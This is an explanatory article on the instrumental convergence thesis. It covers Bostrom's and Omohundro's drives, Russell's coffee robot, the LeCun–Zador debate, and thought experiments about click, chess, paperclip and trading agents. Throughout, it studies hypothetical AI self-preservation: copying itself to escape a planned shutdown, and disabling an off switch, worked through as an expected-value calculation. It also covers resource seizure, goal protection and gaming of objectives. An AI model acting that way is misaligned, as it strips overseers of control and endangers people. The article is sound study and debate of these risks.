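# Instrumental convergence: could an AI with a harmless goal, such as winning advertising clicks, cause a catastrophe?

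## What is instrumental convergence, and how does it differ from a side effect?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. It comes from the study of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where it supports the argument that a system with a harmless commercial goal could still do great damage, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to interfere.

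Suppose a company runs a news website and earns a little each time a visitor clicks on an advertisement. It builds a program to choose which advertisement each visitor sees, with the aim of increasing the number of clicks. That number is the program's *objective*, the quantity that people build, train or tell a system to increase. A system that searches for actions or outputs that score highly on an objective is an *optimiser*. The company ultimately wants readers to find something worth buying and advertisers to renew their contracts, but those outcomes are slow and costly to measure, so it uses clicks as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in.

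The program's best strategy for winning clicks depends on its *planning horizon*, how far into the future it counts the results of its actions. If it counts only the click on the page now loading, nothing that happens next week affects its choice. But if it counts every click over the coming year, its score also depends on whether readers come back and whether the program is still running in eleven months.

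A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, roughly describes an agent as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. A program that only ranks advertisements hardly fits this description. If the company replaced it with a system that writes advertisements, spends a budget and rents servers, and the new system's final goal really were more clicks, then renting servers would be an instrumental goal. That final goal is a further assumption, since training a system on an objective does not guarantee that the system adopts it as a final goal.

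### Bostrom's thesis and his five categories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), four years after the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made much the same point with the example of a chess-playing robot. Bostrom argues that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists five categories of such values, each with conditions that later accounts tend to omit.

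The first category is *self-preservation*. An agent whose final goal reaches some way into the future can usually do more for that goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to do so even if it places no value on its own survival. The click agent has this reason if it counts clicks over a year, but not if it counts only the next click. Bostrom adds that software able to copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. It would still have a reason to protect its goal, which he calls *goal-content integrity*. If the company rewrote the agent next month to sell subscriptions, the year would end with fewer clicks, so the agent has a reason now to prevent the change. In some cases, though, an agent might alter its own final goals, for instance to make a promise credible to a trading partner or to drop parts that take too many resources to store.

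*Cognitive enhancement* means better reasoning and better information. An agent that predicts readers more accurately gets more clicks. But thinking takes time and hardware, and an agent with reliable advisers may gain little from its own intelligence. Bostrom's example of intelligence not being worth keeping is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. *Technological perfection* is the search for more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. Here that might be a faster method of matching advertisements to readers. The agent must weigh the gain against the resources needed to get the technology and integrate it. *Resource acquisition* means gathering energy, matter and computers, which are useful for nearly any goal once an agent has the technology to convert them. Bostrom thinks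 gathering resources may often not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks this technology or has equally strong rivals.

Later writers tend to group most of these instrumental goals under *power*, an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Tarsney, for example, treats survival, resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of having more power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's wording: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue them. The second is harder to establish, since an agent may have several goals at once. Thorstad, who is sceptical of the whole argument, points out that money would help with many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness,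 the rule of law and the welfare of others. An agent whose only final goal was clicks would have no such competing concerns, so the argument depends heavily on whether anybody would build one.

According to Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, a strategy must be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing, to count as convergent. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but it is a poor choice if somebody else sells one for $400. The entry gives an informal test: take a large set of goals that short computer programs can express, find the best plan for each, and call a type of action convergent if at least 90 per cent of those plans involve it. The 90 per cent threshold is admittedly arbitrary. "Acquire resources" plausibly passes, while "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" probably fails. The claim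 is about most goals, by default, so a single goal that rules the action out is not a counterexample. The system also doesn't need a separate built-in drive to take the action, just as people buy plane tickets because they want to go somewhere, without any independent urge to buy tickets.

How closely real systems fit the thesis is an empirical question, and Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) treat the thesis as conditional in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They followed a small language model (a program that produces text) through reinforcement learning, which here meant training that rewarded the model for answers an automatic checker could confirm. At 16 points in training they gave it the same 76 tasks, and another model judged whether its answers contained reasoning towards convergent goals, such as evading shutdown or running copies of itself. An intermediate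 stage of training raised the rate from 25.0 per cent at the first point to 38.2 per cent before reinforcement learning began. The rate peaked at 46.1 per cent about 200 steps into reinforcement learning and ended at 11.8 per cent. A second judging model agreed with the first on 69 per cent of answers on average but on only 55 per cent at the peak, so the height of the peak is doubtful, though the final fall is better supported. The test also scores only what the model writes, and a model can write about evading shutdown without having that goal.

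### Why the worry needs the orthogonality thesis

Instrumental convergence would not be very alarming if every sufficiently intelligent system came to value human welfare. Such a system's pursuit of resources would serve human welfare too, and an agent clever enough to take over a data centre for the sake of clicks would also see that clicks are not worth it. In the same paper, Bostrom argues that no one can count on this, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A system far beyond human ability might have no other goal than to calculate digits of pi or count the grains of sand on Boracay, or it might value human welfare. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not make any of them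 easy to build.

Tarsney's reconstruction of the argument also needs the premise that an agent's makers will find it hard to give it the values they intend, or at least hard to be sure they have succeeded before they release it. Intelligence alone will not give an agent good goals, and its designers may fail to do so too.

One objection to orthogonality, from Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), is that the argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the prediction that machines will outstrip humanity requires general intelligence, whereas orthogonality requires only the instrumental kind, so the two premises cannot jointly support the conclusion. Häggström (2021), who has used the argument in his own work, agrees in his reply that their version of it captures an important part of how many researchers think. The objection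 matters less for a click agent than for the general case, because a system might plan well enough to gain a good deal of power without ever reflecting on whether clicks are worth having. Müller and Cannon themselves allow that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

The other objection concerns how language models learn. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that these models absorb human values from the same texts that give them human knowledge, so orthogonality does not apply to them. Such a model would choose intermediate steps that seem plausible to humans, and would not choose a step just because it could in principle lead to the goal. This may well describe many language models, but Bostrom's claim is about what is possible, so well-behaved models do not refute it. They only change how likely the bad combinations of intelligence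 and goals are. The objection also does not cover an optimiser trained only on records of clicks, because it has seen no human writing from which to learn values.

### Three ways for a harmless goal to do harm

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early statement of the general problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that people who start a machine too fast for them to stop had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In one of his examples, a bottle factory is run for maximum productivity, and its owner may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

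Wiener's factory keeps making bottles but does not copy itself or lock the control room door, so a badly chosen purpose can do harm without instrumental convergence. The click case separates the mechanisms more clearly.

A *side effect* is a change in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. Suppose the original program, which only picks advertisements, shows offers of high-interest loans to readers who are short of money because they click on them. The clicks are genuine, but some of these readers end up with debts they cannot repay, which the click count does not measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats the rest as if it did not matter, so an optimiser may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot knocks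 over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Neither the robot nor the advertising program needs a long planning horizon, extra resources or any plan concerning its own off switch to cause such harm. Leaving things out of an objective is not always dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether an omission matters depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the system.

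*Specification gaming* is meeting the objective as stated while defeating its purpose. The click program might put the advertisement exactly where the reader's thumb lands when closing a window. It would get more clicks from people with no interest in the product, and the advertiser would pay for those clicks, but there would be little other harm. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gathered around 60 examples from AI research. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. It broke nothing and gained no power, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the known cases as typically benign.

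The agent with the budget and the one-year horizon can illustrate a convergent instrumental goal. Its advertisements are honest, and readers like them, but the company plans to shut the agent down in June. The agent predicts that stopping would mean fewer clicks from July onwards, so it copies itself to a rented server outside the company's control. The harm is that the company has lost control of its own system, even though the agent has not gamed the click count and no reader is worse off.

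A rough way to tell the cases apart is to ask how the number of clicks would change without the harm. If every borrower had been able to repay, the number would have been the same. If the advertisement were moved away from the reader's thumb, the number would fall, but only by clicks that were worthless to the company. If the rented server were taken away, the company would lose clicks that were useful to it. A better proxy would therefore fix the misplaced advertisement but not prevent the escape, because an agent with the final goal of satisfied customers also has reason to stay switched on.

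Researchers can test for these problems separately. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small simulated worlds to test for side effects, reward gaming and safe interruptibility (whether people can switch an agent off without it resisting). Each world measured the intended behaviour with a score hidden from the agent. However, some researchers classify the problems differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) puts agents that pursue a business target at the expense of law or ethics in the same category as agents that exploit a flaw in the score.

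Instrumental convergence can also make side effects worse. An agent that gathers resources to win clicks affects far more of the world than the loan program does, and its objective also gives no weight to those effects.

### What counts as a catastrophe

*Catastrophe* here means the permanent loss of human control over the future, or harm on a comparable scale. Bad debts, accidental clicks and one runaway copy of an advertising agent are ordinary harms. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger thesis than Bostrom's. A wide range of agents would have to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He observes that most people pursue some money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total control over mankind.

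Tarsney describes several ways a superhuman agent's pursuit of power might cause a catastrophe. Humanity's loss of control might itself be the catastrophe. The agent might also use its power to achieve a final goal that leaves no room for people, as in the story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Or, before achieving its goal, it might wipe out or enslave the people who could threaten its position. Bostrom adds that good behaviour up to that point would be little evidence that the agent is safe, because an agent with a narrow final goal may cooperate only while it expects cooperation to be the best way to achieve that goal.

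## Why would a chess-playing machine resist being switched off?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, posted online in 2007 and published in 2008, Stephen Omohundro imagines a robot whose final goal is to play good chess. He chose chess because it is a simple goal that seems harmless. The robot can't play chess if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, even though nobody gave it a fear of death or any other wish to survive.

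In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote the argument as a single "if ... then" sentence. He said that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood it, while people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to shout objections. The sentence is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the robot has a reason to resist being switched off. Whether the robot acts on that reason depends on whether it knows about the switch, whether it can do anything about it, and whether resisting would let it play more chess overall.

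Whether the machine resists also depends on what "good chess" means. *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of slides from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, defines the robot's goal as the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. If it expects to beat another 1,000 opponents rated 2,000 each, unplugging it today would reduce its expected total by two million points. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) uses a similar goal, winning as many games as possible against good players. Both goals add up chess results over an open-ended future and count nothing else. Omohundro points out that nothing in such a goal counts against murder. If the robot expects an engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the engineer.

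### What each drive depends on

Omohundro argues that the robot would have a set of "drives", meaning tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2012), in *The Future of Computing*, adds that the drives are economic, in that a system can act against one, but doing so sets back its own goal to some extent. Each drive depends on its own premise, and some of the premises are much safer to assume than others.

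The paper begins with *self-improvement*. A better search algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so one change can be worth a great deal. This assumes that the robot can change its own software or find a way to do so. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that barriers would not prevent such changes. If the operating system kept the robot away from its own code, the robot would treat this as another problem to solve. If its makers gave it a revulsion to editing itself, it might build a second program to do the editing. But the robot would already have to be a very good programmer, and a machine can play excellent chess without being able to program at all.

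Changing its own code is also risky for the robot, because a mistake could alter its goal. So Omohundro expects it to study its own workings and write down its goal clearly. He thinks it will end up with a *utility function*, which gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and will choose whatever action has the highest expected utility (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). This drive towards *rationality* rests on a theorem from economics, which he takes to show that any agent that behaves otherwise can be exploited. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could pay for one journey after another and never be better off by its own standards.

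The theorem does not show that an agent will want to fix this. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who assessed the paper in *AI prediction case study 5*, point out that people are not rational in this sense, yet they don't lose money repeatedly. They may fall for extended warranties, but then they stop buying them. An agent that loses only small amounts has little reason to rebuild itself as a maximiser. Doing so is also risky, because a maximiser sacrifices anything that its utility function leaves out, and an agent that understands its own values poorly might lose some of them for good. The pressure to rebuild is strongest where competitors are looking for weaknesses to exploit. Omohundro's argument about the off switch doesn't need this drive, because a robot with some inconsistent preferences can still see that it wins more games when it is on.

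The drive to *preserve the utility function*, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, would lead the robot to resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well. This assumes that it judges a proposed change by the goal it has now. Omohundro allows for a few exceptions, such as a goal that refers to the robot's own stored goal, but he considers them rare. Even on his account, though, resistance depends on what else the system could do, because he describes systems that would accept a change when the alternative is worse. A system that has run out of money might agree to promote a marketer's products in return for payment, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

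If the robot's goal is to win actual games, it also has a reason to protect the way it measures success. Suppose it keeps a count of its wins in memory. A false count wouldn't help it win, so it has reason to keep the count accurate. But if its goal is to make the count as large as possible, it can change the number and stop playing. Designers who use the count as a proxy for winning may therefore get a machine that doesn't try to win at chess.

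Besides resisting being switched off, the robot has reason to store its data in several places, defend itself against intruders and make copies of itself. Omohundro expects that each copy would usually still try to survive, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to chess than of the other copies'. This argument assumes that the robot's survival affects how much chess gets played. A robot that knew its owner would replace it with an identical one the same afternoon would have much less reason to protect itself.

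The last two drives concern resources. *Acquisition* rests on the premise that more resources would mean better chess. More computing power allows a deeper search, and money buys chess books and tutors. Since the goal doesn't include respecting other people's property, Omohundro concludes that the robot would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. He also doubts that simple prohibitions would help, because the robot would still have a use for money. If it cannot go within ten feet of a cash machine, it can rob people eleven feet away, and if it cannot use force, it can hire somebody who will. *Efficiency* means getting more chess out of the resources the robot already has. This drive rests on the premise that the robot will have a long life, since it makes an improvement once and benefits from then on.

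In 2012 Omohundro made the general claim explicit, writing that any goal that needs physical or computational resources will lead to similar subgoals, including in animals, people, companies and political groups with simple goals. This is too strong. Every goal that involves doing something needs resources, but many need only a fixed amount. A machine whose goal is to print one page needs paper and a little electricity, and having more of either would hardly improve its chances. The claim works best for goals like the chess robot's, where more resources keep producing a higher score. Omohundro does exclude what he calls "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, which he says are irrelevant to most real systems.

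Armstrong and his co-authors separate two versions of the thesis. The weak version is that an ordinary AI design could develop the drives, and they think the paper supports it well, because each step makes the machine better at its goal. The strong version is that such a design very probably would develop them, which requires assumptions that the paper does not defend. They test the strong version against people, many of whom turn down powerful careers and some of whom deliberately avoid becoming more rational. Anyone defending it therefore has to explain why AI systems would differ. They find it plausible but unproven that the difference is that an AI's goals would be much simpler than human morality. They still consider the model useful even if it is an idealisation, as supply and demand curves are for economists.

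### The coffee robot as a calculation

In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar argument about a robot told only to fetch coffee. He wrote that it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. He gave a more exact version in a 2019 Facebook argument, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article claiming that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate.

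Russell replied with a toy *Markov decision process* (MDP), a mathematical model of choice made of states, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the agent's best plan always includes pressing that button, although it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

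A slightly different model, with an ordinary off switch, makes it easier to see what this result depends on. The agent begins switched on and without coffee. The task ends either when it delivers the coffee, for a reward of 1, or when somebody switches it off, for a reward of 0. Let *p* be the chance that somebody switches it off before it delivers, and let *c* be the cost of disabling the switch, in the same units as the reward. The agent has two options at the start:

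- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*.
- If it disables the switch, it is certain to deliver, and it gets 1 − *c*.

The agent does better by disabling the switch only if 1 − *c* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *c* is less than *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.01. If *c* is 0, the agent gets 1 by disabling the switch and 0.99 by leaving it alone, so it disables it. If *c* is 0.02, perhaps because the coffee gets a little colder in the meantime, the agent gets only 0.98 by disabling the switch, so it leaves it alone.

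Russell's conclusion holds for any value of *p* above zero because pressing the button in his example doesn't set back the agent's goal at all. He has said elsewhere that the robot must counter any risk to the coffee, but that is false if countering the risk would lose more coffee than it saves. The agent's goal gives it reason to avoid only losses that affect that goal, such as lost time and spilled coffee. It has no reason to avoid injuring a person unless the injury makes the delivery less likely.

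Zador objected that killing people would be very risky for a robot unless it was all-powerful, because other people would retaliate. They might also build "protector robots" whose only purpose is to stop other robots from killing humans. An all-powerful robot, he argued, would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the switch. He concluded that killing everyone would almost never be the best plan.

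The model can include retaliation. If attacking the person carries a 30 per cent chance that others destroy the robot before it delivers anything, the attack is worth 0.7 cups, compared with 0.99 for doing nothing, so Zador is right when the goal is a single cup of coffee.

The answer changes if the robot has a longer task. Suppose it must deliver one cup a day for 100 days, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody switches it off permanently before it delivers. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it will deliver only about 63 cups on average. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much the length of the task matters.

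| What the robot does | Expected cups, one delivery | Expected cups, 100 daily deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.99 | about 63 |
| Disables the switch, at a single cost of 0.02 cups | 0.98 | 99.98 |
| Attacks, with a 30 per cent chance of fatal retaliation | 0.70 | 70 |

Over 100 days, even the attack is better than doing nothing, though it would not be if the chance of retaliation rose above about 37 per cent. Zador's protector robots could therefore make a difference. But the robot could also quietly disable the switch, which is better than either option and gives people much less cause to retaliate. The objection is therefore good evidence against one violent plan but weak evidence against resistance to shutdown in general.

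Russell made part of this point in his reply, noting that a robot which prevents anyone from ever switching it off, as Zador's force field would, is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. He also found the idea of armed protector robots terrifying. But he had defined a particular Markov decision process in which switching off the human is optimal. He compared Zador to someone denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Zador answered that a better comparison would be finding two numbers that add up to 4. He likened the killer coffee robot to choosing 642 and −638, which is a solution but not a natural one.

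Russell and Zador were both right in what they claimed. Russell's single example is enough to show that a machine can have reason to resist without any built-in urge to survive or dominate, but it can't show how often resisting would be the best plan in the real world, which was Zador's question. LeCun raised a related doubt when he said that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, and gave orangutans as an example of animals that do not try to dominate. In the model, the strength of the subgoal is the difference between *p* and *c*. The subgoal is very weak when a shutdown is unlikely or hard to resist, and it can be nearly as strong as the final goal when a shutdown is almost certain and easy to prevent. Orangutans may not try to dominate others because they have little to gain from it.

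Russell, Zador and LeCun never agreed on the situation the machine would be in. Russell was talking about a toy world where the machine could press a button with no drawback, and Zador about a world with armed humans in it. LeCun assumed that designers would add safeguards to the objective, which also changes the goal. To settle whether real machines would resist, they first needed to agree on what the machine can do, how people would respond and which goals it is likely to have. They could then have asked how likely it is that the machine's best plan would be to stay on even if that harmed people.

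### Why chess engines leave the switch alone

Chess engines have played better than any human for many years, but they don't resist being switched off, because their only actions are moves on the board. A conventional engine lists the legal moves in the current position, then the replies to each, and continues for as many moves as time allows. It scores the positions at the end of these lines and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. None of the lines it examines includes a person unplugging the machine. In the terms of the coffee model, the engine has no action for disabling the switch and nothing that represents *p*.

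With a thousand times as much computing power, the engine would look further ahead, but it would still find only chess moves. Engines do carefully manage one resource, their thinking time, because the clock is part of the game and a player who runs out of time usually loses.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a Utrecht University blog post by the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, uses this fact against Omohundro. It argues that a chess program has no goals of its own, since the goals belong to its designers and the program only follows their method for searching through possible moves. Speaking of the program's "goal" may be convenient, but that goal has a meaning only within the search space the designers defined. To win chess games by robbing a bank, the program would have to act outside that space, which the post considers impossible by definition. Somebody might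 reply that the space could be widened to include actions in the world, but the post calls this begging the question. It says that if someone teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, they should not be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

The first part of the critique is correct about engines, which can be extremely powerful at chess without developing any of the drives. Omohundro invited this criticism by claiming in his talk that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would develop them, including all the systems that speakers had discussed at the conference, however people built them. But his argument was about a robot, and he defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking actions in the world. In its drone example, the post accepts that a machine with a wide range of actions could find the harmful ones. The remaining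 dispute is about whether anybody would build such a machine, and calling its behaviour unsurprising doesn't make it safe. Designers can also give a system dangerous options without listing them. Somebody who lets a program type commands into a computer connected to the internet has widened its search space enormously, even if the program was only meant to look up chess openings.

To turn the engine into Omohundro's robot, its makers would have to let it take actions that can affect whether it stays on, such as moving an arm, sending messages or copying files. They would also have to give it a model of itself, so that its predictions include the machine it runs on and the fact that this machine makes no moves when the power is off. Without such a model, a robot with an arm might still knock the plug out or push it back in, but it would have no chess-related reason to do either.

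The robot would also need *a goal that extends over time*, at least past the moment when somebody might switch it off. LeCun observed in the debate that the coffee robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. Likewise, a robot that cares only about the current game has a reason to prevent a shutdown on move 20 but none after checkmate. A short-term goal therefore limits how long the robot has a reason to resist and how much effort resistance is worth. The reason still lasts until the task is finished, which never happens for the robot that wants as many wins as possible.

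A machine needs these additions to work out for itself that it should protect the switch. It could also learn to protect the switch without understanding why. If its makers trained it by trial and error, and it scored higher whenever it happened to block the switch, training could strengthen the blocking even if the machine had no model of itself. LeCun said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because people trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. He added that programs that invent new strategies for reaching an objective existed in games and simple simulations, but that nobody had a good design for one in the real world. That description still fits chess engines, but it fits AI systems in general less well now that language models can operate computers. Some of these models have cheated at chess by interfering with the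 game instead of playing it.

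## Which examples have been used to carry the argument to everyday goals?

Besides chess and coffee, writers have imagined machines that prove theorems, make paperclips, write marketing cards, trade shares or look for a cure for cancer. In every story a harmless goal leads to disaster, but the kinds of harm and the assumptions differ. Some of the goals are *unbounded*, meaning that more is always better. In most of the stories the machine has only one goal and enough power to overcome all resistance, and in a few it follows an instruction literally, ignoring what the person obviously meant.

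### Proofs and digits of pi

In the earliest of these stories, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI kills everyone by turning all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware for the task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, told the story in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). It may come from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, but the evidence is weak. Yudkowsky wrote only that he recalled first hearing a slightly different version from Minsky, and the Alignment Forum's short wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* lists Minsky as a possible source.

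Yudkowsky considered two ways this could happen. In the first, the AI cares about people but fails to foresee that converting the solar system would hurt them. He thought this unlikely, because an AI capable of converting the solar system would be clever enough to notice, and similar but smaller mistakes would show up in the laboratory first. In the second, the programmers make the proof a final goal, perhaps the only one. Yudkowsky called this "sheer gibbering stupidity", because people who want a proof want it for some further reason, and not badly enough to kill six billion people. The programmers would be giving the machine one of their own instrumental goals as a final goal, without the reasons that kept it within limits.

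The Riemann story therefore depends mainly on the machine having enormous power and a single goal, which needn't be unbounded. A proof is either finished or not, but until it is finished the machine has reason to gather hardware, because it doesn't know how much computation the proof will take. Yudkowsky, who was already writing about "convergent subgoals", added that converting the whole solar system might bring only a tiny gain, but an AI whose goals gave no weight to anything already there would do it anyway. As with the coffee robot, this is true only if the conversion doesn't hinder the goal.

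A machine that calculates digits of pi never finishes, because pi has infinitely many digits. Bostrom used this example in 2012 and argued that an AI with such a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. In a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser, another writer on AI risk, said the machine would use all available resources for computation and eliminate people, because they might interfere by building nuclear bombs or rival AIs. This is a clear case of instrumental convergence, because eliminating people helps the machine calculate more digits. The digits are genuine, so it isn't gaming its objective. But nobody needs endless digits of pi, and the example doesn't explain why anyone would build such a powerful machine to calculate them.

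### Why paperclips?

The most famous example appears in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom argues that a superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have human motives. It could have the goal of serving humanity, with no desire to rebel. It could equally have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he describes well-meaning programmers making a big mistake in designing the goal system, which leads the machine to turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

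Bostrom did not offer this as a prediction. He called the paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas and never said what the programmers' mistake was. He concluded that developing superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, seemed safest because it could help prevent other disasters, such as a war fought with nanotechnology.

According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips seem to pose little danger and carry little emotional weight. Readers might blame the disaster on war if the machine's goal were to win wars, or start weighing the lives saved if its goal were to cure cancer. Paperclips avoid these distractions, but they also make it hard to learn anything from the example about the goals people really give machines.

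The entry also says that Yudkowsky mentioned the idea first, on a mailing list, and has since complained that people misunderstood it. Many readers thought the lesson was that people might give an AI the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky says he meant that people might give an AI one goal and its internal processes might then settle on another that looks completely arbitrary to humans, such as making tiny molecular squiggles in the shape of paperclips. Better instructions might prevent the first problem but not the second. If Yudkowsky's version is right, a company could ask for clicks and get an AI that pursues a different goal.

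The paperclip story assumes an AI with a single, unbounded goal and great power. In 2003, Bostrom recommended the single goal as a safety measure, arguing that a friendly AI with one clearly defined top goal would stay friendly. He later called this argument goal-content integrity. He accepted that people may not have a top goal, in which case the argument need not apply to them. Developers of today's language models don't write a single top goal into them, so his recommendation is now a weaker reason to expect single-goal machines.

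In the usual story, the machine gains power by improving its own intelligence until it is far beyond human level. The Alignment Forum suggests that this may be unnecessary. If AI systems already ran most of society, a machine with roughly human abilities might take over with some narrow trick. It would need less power of its own only because people had already given AI systems so much.

### From marketing cards to share trading

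Tim Urban's story about a robot called Turry, from his blog Wait But Why (2015), is closer to ordinary business. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), Muehlhauser wrote that Urban's two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since 2006. He agreed with them in general but thought many details needed correcting.

In the story, a start-up with 15 employees builds a robot arm, Turry, to write marketing mail, because people are more likely to open an envelope that looks handwritten. Turry practises writing one short message to customers, photographs each card and compares it with thousands of handwriting samples. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as possible, and to keep finding ways to improve. It gets steadily better at improving itself. One day it asks for examples of casual English, and the team connects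 it to the internet for an hour, breaking an industry-wide safety rule. A month later, everyone on Earth dies within a day. Turry starts turning the planet into solar panels, paper, pens and copies of itself, then sends probes into space to do the same elsewhere.

Turry takes over the Earth because doing so lets it write more cards, which makes this another case of instrumental convergence. It isn't specification gaming, because the cards are good. The words "as many as you can" matter a great deal, since the company only wanted Turry to practise and could have asked for 1,000 cards a day. The story also assumes an extraordinary growth in power. The engineers believe that Turry is far below human intelligence when they connect it to the internet, yet a month later it can kill the whole human race. The connection has become easier to believe since 2015, because companies now routinely connect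 AI systems to the internet, so a modern version of the story wouldn't need anyone to break a rule.

Share-trading programs are an even more ordinary example, because investment funds already use them. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy called algorithmic trading "a central example of AI risk" in the title of a 2018 post, which GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* lists among posts about paperclips. Suppose a fund tells an AI trader to make the fund's account as large as possible. Few funds could name a sum at which they would want it to stop, so the goal is unbounded in practice. A dangerous trader would also be hard to spot because accumulating money is its job, whereas Turry's owners would notice that something was wrong if it began buying power stations.

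The kind of harm depends on what the trader can do. It might bet that a company's shares will fall and then spread false rumours about the company, with the lost jobs as a side effect. Like the chess robot, it might also game its objective by editing the record of its own balance, or try to stop the fund from closing it down. But a program that can only place orders to buy and sell is far from able to threaten humanity. To cause a catastrophe, the trader would also need to be able to send messages, hire people or break into computers, and have enough power to defeat anyone who tried to stop it.

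### Two stories about curing cancer

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, once used an example that Kaufman also quotes. A pharmaceutical company uses algorithms to design new compounds and gives them more and more freedom because people can no longer keep up with them. Eventually it gives them the goal of "reducing the incidence of cancer". They propose a drug that prevents cancer very effectively, and over several years it comes into use everywhere. Then a molecular clock in the drug releases a poison that kills everyone with traces of the drug in their body. The algorithms made the drug beneficial only so that people would take the poison, and they have achieved their goal because the people it killed can no longer get cancer.

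This is a catastrophic case of specification gaming. Unlike in the stories about pi and Turry, the algorithms don't need to collect resources or stay switched on. The company could turn them off years before the poison acts, and everyone would still die. The story assumes that the algorithms take the goal literally, since nobody who asks for less cancer wants the patients to die first. It also assumes that they are good enough at biology to design a poison that stays hidden through testing and years of use.

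Thorstad quotes a different cancer story from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on them, since this is the fastest way to find a cure.

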